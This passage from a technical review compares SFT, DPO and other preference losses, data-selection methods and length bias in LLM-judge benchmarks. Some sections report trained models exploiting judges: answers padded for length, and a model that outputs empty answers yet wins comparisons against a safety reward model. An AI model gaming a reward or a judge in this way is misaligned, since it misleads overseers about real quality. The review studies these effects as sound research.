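An experiment can isolate the effect of the objective only if SFT and preference optimisation train on the same text. The natural baseline is continued SFT on the winning answers alone. AlpacaFarm's version, Binary FeedME, gained nothing in simulation, while DPO gained ten points from the same kind of data. But the SFT model had written those winning answers itself, so it had little to learn from copying them.

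A better test uses answers from other models. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, then applied preference losses to the full pairs. Two of the losses, ORPO and ASFT, were designed to avoid a separate SFT stage by adding a preference term to the SFT loss and training the base model on both at once. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried them after a separate SFT stage, with and without the SFT term.

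| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |
| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO in one stage, from the base model | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ASFT without its SFT term | 16.4 | 10.6 |
| SFT, then ASFT with its SFT term | 11.4 | 7.5 |
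| ASFT in one stage, from the base model | 14.5 | 7.5 |

DPO added almost 17 points to the length-controlled win rate. Its only new data was the losing answers, so a stronger teacher can't explain the gain. Extra training might, because the SFT model didn't get a second round of SFT to match the DPO stage. But more SFT seems unlikely to have helped much. ORPO scored 13.4% with the SFT term in the second stage and 24.1% without it, possibly because the term held the model close to the example answers.

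This is the best evidence here that the objective itself matters, but it seems to conflict with the GPT-4 experiment, in which DPO added almost nothing. The quality of the examples may explain the difference. When the SFT answers come from the strongest available model, imitation already moves the student much closer to what the critic favours. With answers from a mixed collection, the model can learn from comparisons which differences between answers matter, and DPO can push it beyond the better answer in the pair.

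GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback's comparisons, and a version of GPT-4 judges both benchmarks, so during DPO the model may learn from the losing answers what GPT-4 dislikes. The common recipe of SFT on UltraChat followed by DPO on UltraFeedback also has the teacher-critic gap, because GPT-3.5 wrote UltraChat's answers but GPT-4 labelled the preferences. A large gain from DPO in that recipe therefore doesn't show that SFT has reached its limit.

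### Do the preference losses differ from each other?

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to DPO, usually reporting that their new loss performs best. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight of them under one protocol. Each run took a model fine-tuned on UltraChat and trained it further on UltraFeedback. For most losses, they searched at least six values of the strength parameter $\beta$ and four learning rates. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

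They classify the losses in two ways. One is the score that a loss assigns to an answer. DPO's score is the log-ratio between the model's probability and the frozen copy's. ORPO and ASFT instead use the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the answer's probability averaged over its tokens, so they need no frozen copy. The other distinction is how a loss uses the scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ of the winning and losing answers. A pairwise loss depends on their difference, while a pointwise loss treats each answer separately. In the versions that correspond to ORPO and ASFT, these are

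$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(s_w - s_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log \sigma(\beta s_w) - \log \sigma(-\beta s_l)$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$, the winning answer scores 1 and the losing answer scores −1. The pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 0.63. If both scores rise by 2, to 3 and 1, the margin is unchanged, so the pairwise loss stays at 0.13. The pointwise loss rises to 1.36 because the losing answer now has a positive score. Pointwise training therefore moves both scores even when the model already ranks the pair correctly.

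The best scores after tuning were as follows.

| Method | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
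| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 |

On the smaller model, all eight losses fall within about a point of each other. On the larger one, the pairwise losses cluster about five points above the pointwise ones. ORPO and ASFT use the same log-odds score but finish first and last on AlpacaEval 2, so the score can't explain the gap between the groups. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled.

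The four pairwise losses took the top four places among the eight methods on every measure for Llama 3.1 8B, and the same division appeared with Mistral 7B. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the grouping had nothing to do with performance, the pairwise losses would take the top four places in any one ranking only once in 70 times (p = 0.014). Gorbatovski and colleagues apparently chose settings by the benchmark scores that they then reported, which helps methods with more attempts. But this favoured the lower-ranked group. On Llama 3.1 8B, NCA, which belongs to that group, had 36 combinations of settings, while DPO had 18 and SimPO only seven.

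Within the pairwise group, the ranking depends on the test. IPO came first on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, and SimPO came first on Arena-Hard. The paper's conclusion that every method performs about as well as DPO or worse is fair for the length-controlled scores. On the raw win rate, however, ORPO led DPO on Llama 3.1 8B by 28.6% to 23.7%. Adjusting for length shrinks that lead to 1.4 points, so much of it probably came from longer answers.

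To test the pairwise advantage more directly, the researchers took two further scores and changed only how the loss used each one. They tested these on mathematics problems, where they could check answers without an LLM judge. On Qwen2.5-14B, the pairwise version of AlphaPO averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. For forward-KL, a variant of DPO, the figures were 28.4% and 27.5%. The pairwise version scored higher both times, but the exact formula can matter too, since pairwise forward-KL scored below all four of the standard pointwise losses, which averaged about 31%.

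Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the difference between pointwise and pairwise losses depends on the model's capacity. On easy tasks, a model has enough capacity to shift the scores and still learn the ranking, and on very hard tasks neither kind of loss works well. Pointwise losses should be at the greatest disadvantage on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their experiment on summarising Reddit posts fits the easy case. With GPT-4o as judge, seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, while SFT won 35.6%. In a toy ranking task in the paper's first version, a tiny network scored 42% with pointwise training and 44% with pairwise training, while a larger one scored 71% and 89% respectively.

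### How much comes from tuning?

The study's most cited figures are gains on AlpacaEval 2 of 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. The abstract of the first version attributes these gains to both a separate SFT stage and the new parameter $\beta$, but the experiments show that they came from tuning $\beta$ alone, on models that already had the SFT stage. In the UltraFeedback experiment above, adding the SFT stage raised ORPO by 9.3 points and ASFT by 1.9.

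Neither change supplies new data or a stronger teacher. For ASFT, the gain from tuning one number is larger than the gap between the pairwise and pointwise groups. The gain was even larger on the Reddit summaries, at 43 points, and took ASFT from losing most comparisons to winning 87% of them. If researchers tune their own method but run competing methods at default settings, the resulting ranking could easily reflect only the difference in tuning.

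The same problem affects comparisons between DPO and SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results on UltraFeedback with $\beta$ between 0.003 and 0.01. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO, and they set $\beta$ to 0.05 for every model. The best $\beta$ depends on the dataset and model, so 0.05 may have been reasonable for theirs, but tuning DPO better might have narrowed the gap between it and SFT on GPT-4's answers.

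Another comparison shows that a near-tie is hard to interpret when tuning is uncertain. Huang and Galatolo (2026), in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then ran DPO on the preference pairs. An LLM judge compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts directly, without a reference model.

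| Judge | DPO wins (%) | Ties (%) | SFT wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.6 | 61.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.6 | 55.0 | 18.4 |

Many of the smaller judge's ties, which made up 61% of its comparisons, may reflect sensitivity to the order of the answers rather than a lack of effect from DPO. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and Huang and Galatolo counted a tie whenever its two verdicts disagreed. The larger judge had fewer ties and showed a clearer advantage for DPO, with 133 wins and 92 losses. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, compared with about 11% for the smaller judge's 108 wins and 85 losses. The better judge therefore revealed some of the difference that the smaller one missed, but the difference is small. If each tie counts as half a win, DPO scores 54% with the larger judge.

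DPO may also have changed this model very little. Huang and Galatolo mainly studied methods that save memory by estimating updates without backpropagation. According to the larger judge, two of these methods tied with SFT on only 37% of prompts, and one of them was clearly worse than SFT. The paper describes a search over settings for the memory-saving methods, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, but no search for ordinary DPO. A DPO run that left most answers nearly unchanged would produce the same pattern of many ties and a small lead.

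### How little supervised training is enough?

Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 208,000 conversations before applying each preference loss. With about 10% of the data, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score. Skipping SFT gave much worse results with every preference loss. These findings support the 10% split that Sharma and colleagues used. They also mean that it is hard to tell from a preference method's final score whether its SFT stage used a large dataset or a small one.

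URIAL, introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), goes further and does no training. It puts a fixed prompt before each user's question, containing general instructions and three example questions with well-written answers. The base model then continues in the same style. On the researchers' own test set, with OpenAI models as judges, strong base models with this prompt scored about as well as versions trained with SFT or preference optimisation. The researchers argued that alignment training mostly changes style, and that the base model already contains the knowledge in the answers.

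In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the near-tie didn't hold on MT-Bench, a standard benchmark. URIAL scored below fine-tuned models, especially when the base model was strong. Adding more examples to the prompt didn't reliably help. Choosing examples by their effect on the score narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

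## Does careful selection of training data beat random or longest-first selection?

Gorbatovski and colleagues got nearly the full benefit of SFT from about 10% of UltraChat. Many researchers hope to select such a subset carefully enough to match or beat the full dataset. Two simple baselines for their methods are choosing examples at random and keeping those with the longest answers.

### Hand-picked, machine-graded or simply long

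In 2023, two groups argued for quality over quantity in training data. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000 examples by hand. They took 750 question-and-answer pairs from community forums, guided by signs of quality such as upvotes, and wrote another 250 themselves to add variety, keeping the style of the answers uniform. For AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues automated the filtering. They had GPT-3.5 grade each of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, whose answers came from text-davinci-003, from 1 to 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5.

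Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, instead kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on this set, on LIMA, on the 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus grades, and on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers to 1,030 instructions from five test sets. The longest-1,000 model beat the LIMA model on 46.3% of instructions, lost on 28.3% and tied on the rest. It also beat the other two models, and the results were similar with Google's PaLM-2 as the judge. AlpaGasus would have discarded most of the longest examples, because GPT-3.5 had graded them 3.5.

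On AlpacaEval 2 the differences are smaller and less consistent. These are raw win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-2-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| Top 1,000 by AlpaGasus grade | 2.69 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 6.76 | 5.64 |
| Longest 1,000 | 3.16 | 7.13 | 4.80 |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00 | 11.74 | 8.44 |

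With Llama-2-7B, training on the 1,000 long answers beats training on LIMA by the equivalent of three or four prompts out of 805. With Llama-2-13B, LIMA is ahead. Improving the answers mattered more than choosing among them. The largest gain, between 2.8 and 4.6 points, came from having GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the long answers.

### Is length the whole explanation?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the judges' bias toward long answers doesn't fully explain their result, and some of their evidence is good. They prompted Mistral-7B models to write answers of similar length, averaging 184 tokens for the longest-1,000 model and 197 for the full-Alpaca model. Both judges still preferred the longest-1,000 model, which also won a similar comparison with AlpaGasus.

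Two of their other tests are weaker. In one, they prevented the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, but forcing a model to continue after it has finished probably just adds padding. In the other, they doubled the maximum answer length, which made their best model's answers 38% longer on average without raising its win rate. The higher limit only affects answers that had reached the old limit of 2,048 tokens, and answers that long may well be repetitive.

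None of the matched-length tests includes LIMA, the strongest competitor. Zhao and colleagues point out that their longest-1,000 model's answers were about as long as the LIMA model's on the five test sets. On AlpacaEval 2, however, their model's answers were a third longer than the LIMA model's.

The human study has the same gap, because it compared the longest-1,000 model only with the model trained on all of Alpaca. Evaluators, who were told to ignore length, preferred the longest-1,000 model in 71.0% of 425 judgements. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, which need no judge, training on LIMA raised Llama-2-7B's average from 53.1% to 55.9%, while the longest 1,000 and AlpaGasus each added only about one point.

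So the advantage over the full Alpaca set is probably real, since it held when answer lengths were matched and when humans were the judges. The evidence for an advantage over LIMA comes from LLM judges and from answers whose lengths the researchers didn't control.

### Random samples from large pools

Alpaca is small and comes from a single source, whereas developers often choose from hundreds of thousands or millions of examples from many sources. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on two larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with a million examples from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. Each method picked 10,000 examples to fine-tune Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The baseline was five random draws of the same size. The tests covered maths, reasoning, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, and none used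 an LLM judge.

Some of the methods score each example's quality or difficulty, and others aim for a varied set. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), for example, is the ratio

$$\text{IFD}(Q,A) = \frac{s(A \mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

where $s(A \mid Q)$ is the model's average loss per token on answer $A$ after reading question $Q$, and $s(A)$ is the same loss without the question. If the losses are 1.8 and 2.0, the ratio is 0.9, which means the question barely helped the model predict the answer. IFD treats such examples as difficult and keeps them. On OpenHermes, this produced a set of very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens.

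Xia and colleagues found no method significantly better than random selection, with p-values of 0.30 or higher. But their test compares scores pooled across benchmarks, and those scores range from about 30% to over 80%. Differences between benchmarks can easily hide differences between methods, so the test isn't strong evidence that the methods perform equally well.

The average scores are more informative. Testing six methods on two models and two data pools gives 24 comparisons. If each method were another random draw, it would beat all five baseline draws one time in six, or about four times in 24. The methods beat all five in five comparisons, but scored below the worst random draw in ten. Some were also slow. ZIP, which uses file compression to avoid repetitive examples, had the best averages on WildChat but took about a week to select 50,000 examples.

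Longest-first selection beat random selection for at least one model. Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples into clusters and selected by token length within each cluster. Llama-3-8B then averaged 56.2% with OpenHermes and 55.5% with WildChat, compared with 54.0% and 54.4% for the best random draws. Qwen2-7B, which had higher scores before fine-tuning, scored within the range of the random draws. There was no judge, so a judge's bias can't explain Llama's gain, but the clustering may have contributed to it.

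Random selection may do well partly because it preserves the variety of the pool. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) found that random subsets matched the full data's mix of clusters more closely than subsets chosen by any of five difficulty-based methods. Models trained on subsets that matched the mix better also tended to be more accurate, with correlations between mismatch and accuracy from −0.71 to −0.90. However, these correlations combine subsets of different sizes, and a small subset both covers less of the pool and gives the model less training.

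A more direct test was to select one example at random from each cluster. This did about as well as random selection on three narrow question-answering datasets. On a 50,000-example sample of Tülu 3, a broad training mixture, it did better on some tests. With 5% of the data, it scored 62.6% on MMLU, a knowledge test, compared with 61.2% for random selection and 62.2% for training on all the data. On coding, it scored almost five points lower than random selection with 5% of the data, but almost three points higher with 25%.

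Selection can also beat random sampling when it targets the tasks the model will need to do. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested selection methods on a pool of 5.8 million examples. Most lost to random selection, but one called RDS+ consistently won. RDS+ starts with a small set of examples from the target tasks and uses the model's internal activations to find similar ones in the pool. After training on 326,000 examples, Llama 2 7B averaged 50.9% over seven tests with RDS+, 47.5% with a random sample balanced across data sources, and 44.5% with an unbalanced random sample. Balancing the sources therefore raised the average by 3.0 points, nearly as much as the further 3.4 points gained with RDS+.

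RDS+ selected training data using target examples from the tests, which random selection did not use. When Ivison and colleagues used WildChat conversations as the target examples instead, the average was 47.8%, about the same as balanced random selection. With Arena-Hard prompts it was 50.4%, so the target examples don't have to come from the tests themselves. RDS+ also needs extra computation, which was worthwhile only for sets of about 326,000 examples or more. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports only a small improvement over random selection when the pool and the target examples came from the same source.

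The choice of test could have reversed some of these conclusions. A study that relied only on an LLM judge would have ranked IFD among the best selection methods. On AlpacaEval, which uses such a judge and was one of Ivison and colleagues' seven tests, IFD scored 57.4% and balanced random selection 43.2%. But IFD had the lowest average over all seven tests, at 35.7%, and it scored 17.0% on reading comprehension, compared with 87.9% for random selection. Ivison and colleagues attribute IFD's AlpacaEval result to the GPT-written data it selects.

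### Choosing preference pairs during online training

Every preference pair needs a label, so choosing pairs well could save money. Oh, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026) using online DPO, in which the model writes new training pairs as it learns. At each of 625 steps, the current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch. A selection rule picks pairs of these answers, a judge labels the winner in each pair, and a DPO update trains the model on the labeled pairs. The frozen copy in the DPO loss remains the original SFT model throughout.

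The baseline picks pairs at random. The alternative, active preference learning (APL), first looks for prompts on which the model is uncertain. It estimates uncertainty from $M$ sampled answers:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)} \mid x\big)$$

APL gives a prompt a high score if the model assigns low probability to its own answers. For example, if two answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −60, the score is 50, and APL would choose that prompt over one with a score of 12. APL then takes the answer pairs from the chosen prompts with the largest gap $|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)|$, where $r$ is DPO's implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the current model and the SFT model.

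The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B, with 10,000 examples each from Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data and UltraFeedback. The judges were three sizes of GPT-5 and three reward models: DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (trained for safety). The GPT-5 judges also judged a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the final model against the SFT model. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks and ran every setting with three random seeds.

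| Data | Judge | Model | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, APL (%) | Accuracy change, random (points) | Accuracy change, APL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 96.5 | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
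| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 | 43.9 | +1.1 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0 | 56.0 | −9.6 | −9.4 |

Random selection had a higher average win rate than APL in 17 of the 27 combinations of data, judge and model. It also won all six comparisons with a GPT-5 judge. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random selection.

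Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers are already so informative that almost any pair works. That would explain a tie, but not why random selection did better under the GPT-5 judges. APL's selection rule may be part of the reason. DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, and APL selects pairs where the model's implicit rewards differ most. If the judge usually agrees with the model, many of the pairs APL selects for labeling have little effect on training.

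### High win rates from damaged models

More seriously, Oh and colleagues report that some models with win rates above 90% on the harmlessness data, with DeBERTa as judge, had lost more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy. The averages in the table are harder to interpret because they can hide large differences between seeds. For Llama-3.2-3B with random selection, the reported variation between seeds implies that one run won only about 29% of comparisons while the other two won over 90%. If the 29% run also accounted for most of the lost accuracy, its low win rate did reflect the damage.

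Other runs show the problem more clearly. With DeBERTa as judge, Qwen3-1.7B won 97.9% of comparisons but lost about five points of accuracy, with little variation between seeds. In a Gemma-2B run with Beaver as judge, all 16 sampled answers were empty from step 500 onwards, yet the win rate was above 70%. Beaver is a reward model trained for safety, and empty answers may have scored well because they can't be harmful.

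APL prevented some of these failures. On the harmlessness data, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 points with random pairs when DeBERTa was the judge and 9.6 when Beaver was, but almost nothing with APL. Oh and colleagues see this as APL's clearest benefit. But it wasn't reliable. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points with either method, and with DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost accuracy only with APL. The study tested only one active selection rule, on models of at most seven billion parameters, so a different rule might do better.

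### Where selection has beaten random

The best results for selection come from offline training, where the researchers start with a fixed set of labelled pairs. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, look for pairs with a clear winner. Their method, BeeS, first trains a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. It then measures how strongly this model's implicit reward and a separate reward model each favour the labelled winner, and converts the two margins into probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the label is right. It combines them as

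$$p = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If both probabilities are 0.8, the result is 0.94. If one is 0.8 and the other 0.2, the result is 0.5, and the pair ranks low. BeeS keeps the highest-ranked pairs.

In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start with pairs labelled on separate qualities, such as truthfulness or helpfulness. They train a small reward model for each quality and keep the pairs where the models for the other qualities agree most strongly with the label. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) select prompts instead of pairs. They have the model write five answers to each prompt and use a reward model to estimate each answer's probability of beating each of the others. They then keep the prompts where these probabilities vary most, because prompts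 with nearly equal answers can produce only small DPO updates.

All of the following models trained on UltraFeedback or its prompts, and the scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Study | Share kept | Starting model | Selected (%) | Random (%) | All data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 10% | Llama-3-8B after SFT | 19.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | 10% | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.0 | 22.7 | 28.6 |
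| Zhang and colleagues | 30% | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | 26.1 | 19.6 | 21.1 |
| Guo and colleagues | 50% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.2 | 34.9 | – |
| Guo and colleagues | 50% | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.2 | 31.0 | – |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.3 | – | 32.5 |

The gains of six or seven points over random selection are too large to be near-ties, but they don't require an elaborate rule. When Deng and colleagues ranked pairs only by the small model's margin, Llama-3-8B scored 19.3% after SFT, almost the same as with the full BeeS formula.

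Bad labels probably explain much of the advantage of careful selection. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pairs whose label on one quality conflicted with the overall preference. As it rose from 10% to 30%, the score for training on all the data fell from 21.1% to 16.4%, while the score for their selected subset fell only from 26.1% to 24.7%. Deng and colleagues trained models on pairs whose labels contradicted their reward model's ranking. On UltraFeedback, the win rate against text-davinci-003 was 26% with these pairs and 83% with random pairs. A random sample contains bad labels in the same proportion as the full dataset, whereas selection can remove them. The same seems to apply to SFT data. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports its largest gains over full-data training on noisier pools, including 4.9 points for Llama 3 on one of them.

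The size of the subset matters too. Guo and colleagues kept half of the prompts, and a random half shares about half of its prompts with the selected half, which limits how different the results can be. Their pairs were also cleaner before selection, because they used the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. But clean pairs alone don't remove the benefit of selection. Deng and colleagues built pairs in a similar way for another experiment, and training on the best 10% still beat training on a random 10% by 5 to 10 points. Guo and colleagues' own 10% experiment has no random subset for comparison, so we can't tell how much of its result came from choosing well and how much from training on less data.

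The training settings may have widened the gap in Deng and colleagues' main comparison. They used the same learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for every subset, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results on UltraFeedback with a $\beta$ of 0.01 or less. Clear pairs lowered the training loss faster, so the random 10% subset may only have needed more training or different settings to catch up.

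Selection can still help in online training. Deng and colleagues also ran three rounds of DPO in which the model wrote new answers each time, and BeeS kept 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs per round. The final models' raw and length-controlled win rates were both two to four points higher than those of models trained on all the pairs. Unlike APL, which selects pairs before the judge labels them, BeeS selects them after a reward model has scored the answers, so it can discard doubtful labels. Selecting earlier can reduce the amount of labelling, but it means APL can't filter out the judge's mistakes.

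## How much of a win rate comes from length and style?

Simple and elaborate methods often both make a model's answers longer. In AlpacaFarm, PPO more than doubled their length. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples also wrote long answers. If the judge favours long answers, this shared effect can give the two kinds of method nearly equal win rates.

### Preference training that mostly taught length

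Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in preference training came from longer answers. They ran PPO on Llama-7B models with three sources of preferences: human judgements of long answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between chat replies (RLCD). They grouped the SFT and PPO models' answers by length in 20-token bins and compared average rewards within each bin. A gain within a bin can't come from length. The rest of the gain comes from PPO moving answers into longer bins, where the reward model gives higher scores.

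They also trained models with a reward that ignored content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is a target length. With $L = 120$ tokens, the value used for RLCD, an answer of 60 tokens scores 0.5 and an answer of 120 tokens scores 1, whatever it contains. An even simpler baseline was to sample eight answers from the SFT model and keep the longest. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared each model's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per setting.

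| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean answer length, PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length (%) | 2.0 | 53.4 | 27.2 |
| Win rate against SFT, PPO with reward model (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate against SFT, PPO with length-only reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Win rate against SFT, longest of 8 SFT answers (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |

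The 2.0% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few SFT answers were as long as the PPO answers. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the SFT model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of it. Stack differs partly because its SFT answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

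In all three settings, the judge scored the model trained only to hit a target length within two points of the model trained with a reward model learned from thousands of preferences.

The judge's preferences depended on more than length. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers were longer than those of the length-only PPO model but won only about half of their comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to write more descriptively to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the answers got longer, but the length-only win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

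Much of the problem lay in the reward models, which exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers in the data. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the preference labels only 56% to 63% of the time, but the reward models' scores had correlations with length of 0.55 to 0.72. When the researchers balanced the Stack pairs by length, PPO produced answers shorter than the SFT model's, and these won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO's answers. So preference optimisation can improve a win rate without adding length. The same balancing failed on WebGPT, where it left the reward model barely more accurate than guessing.

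### Estimating the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate is an attempt to take this advantage out of the score. Dubois and colleagues model the judge's verdict on each prompt with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

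As before, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first term is the general strength of the tested model $m$ relative to the reference model $b$. In the second term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi_m$ is the strength of the length effect for this model. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, making a very long answer even longer adds little to this term. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, and the $\psi$ values measure how strongly difficulty affects each model.

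The calculation starts with a joint regression over all models on the leaderboard, which estimates $\gamma_x$ for each of the 805 prompts. A separate regression for each model then fits that model's $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ to the judge's verdicts, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. Finally, the software sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every prompt and averages the results.

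In an invented example with two prompts, a simple baseline writes answers one standard deviation longer than the reference model's, while an elaborate method matches the reference model's length and has better content. With $\phi = 0.8$, the baseline's length term is $0.8 \times \tanh(1)$, or 0.61.

| Model | Prompt | Model term | Prompt term | Length term | Win probability (%) | With length term at zero (%) |
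|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Easy | −1.8 | +0.5 | +0.61 | 33.4 | 21.4 |
| Simple baseline | Hard | −1.8 | −0.5 | +0.61 | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| Elaborate method | Easy | −1.2 | +0.5 | 0 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| Elaborate method | Hard | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The raw win rates are nearly tied at 24.5% and 24.3%, but after the correction they are 15.3% and 24.3%. The correction can also shrink a gap, as it did with ORPO's raw lead over DPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments.

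On the real leaderboard, the correction changed some rankings a lot. A version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. An open Mistral model that combined DPO with best-of-16, and whose answers were 28% longer than the reference model's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though that increase could be chance, since Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07.

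### What the correction leaves behind

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by asking six models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Length control narrowed that range to 41.9%–51.6%. Other models showed less improvement.

| Model | Raw, concise to verbose (%) | Length-controlled, concise to verbose (%) |
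|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
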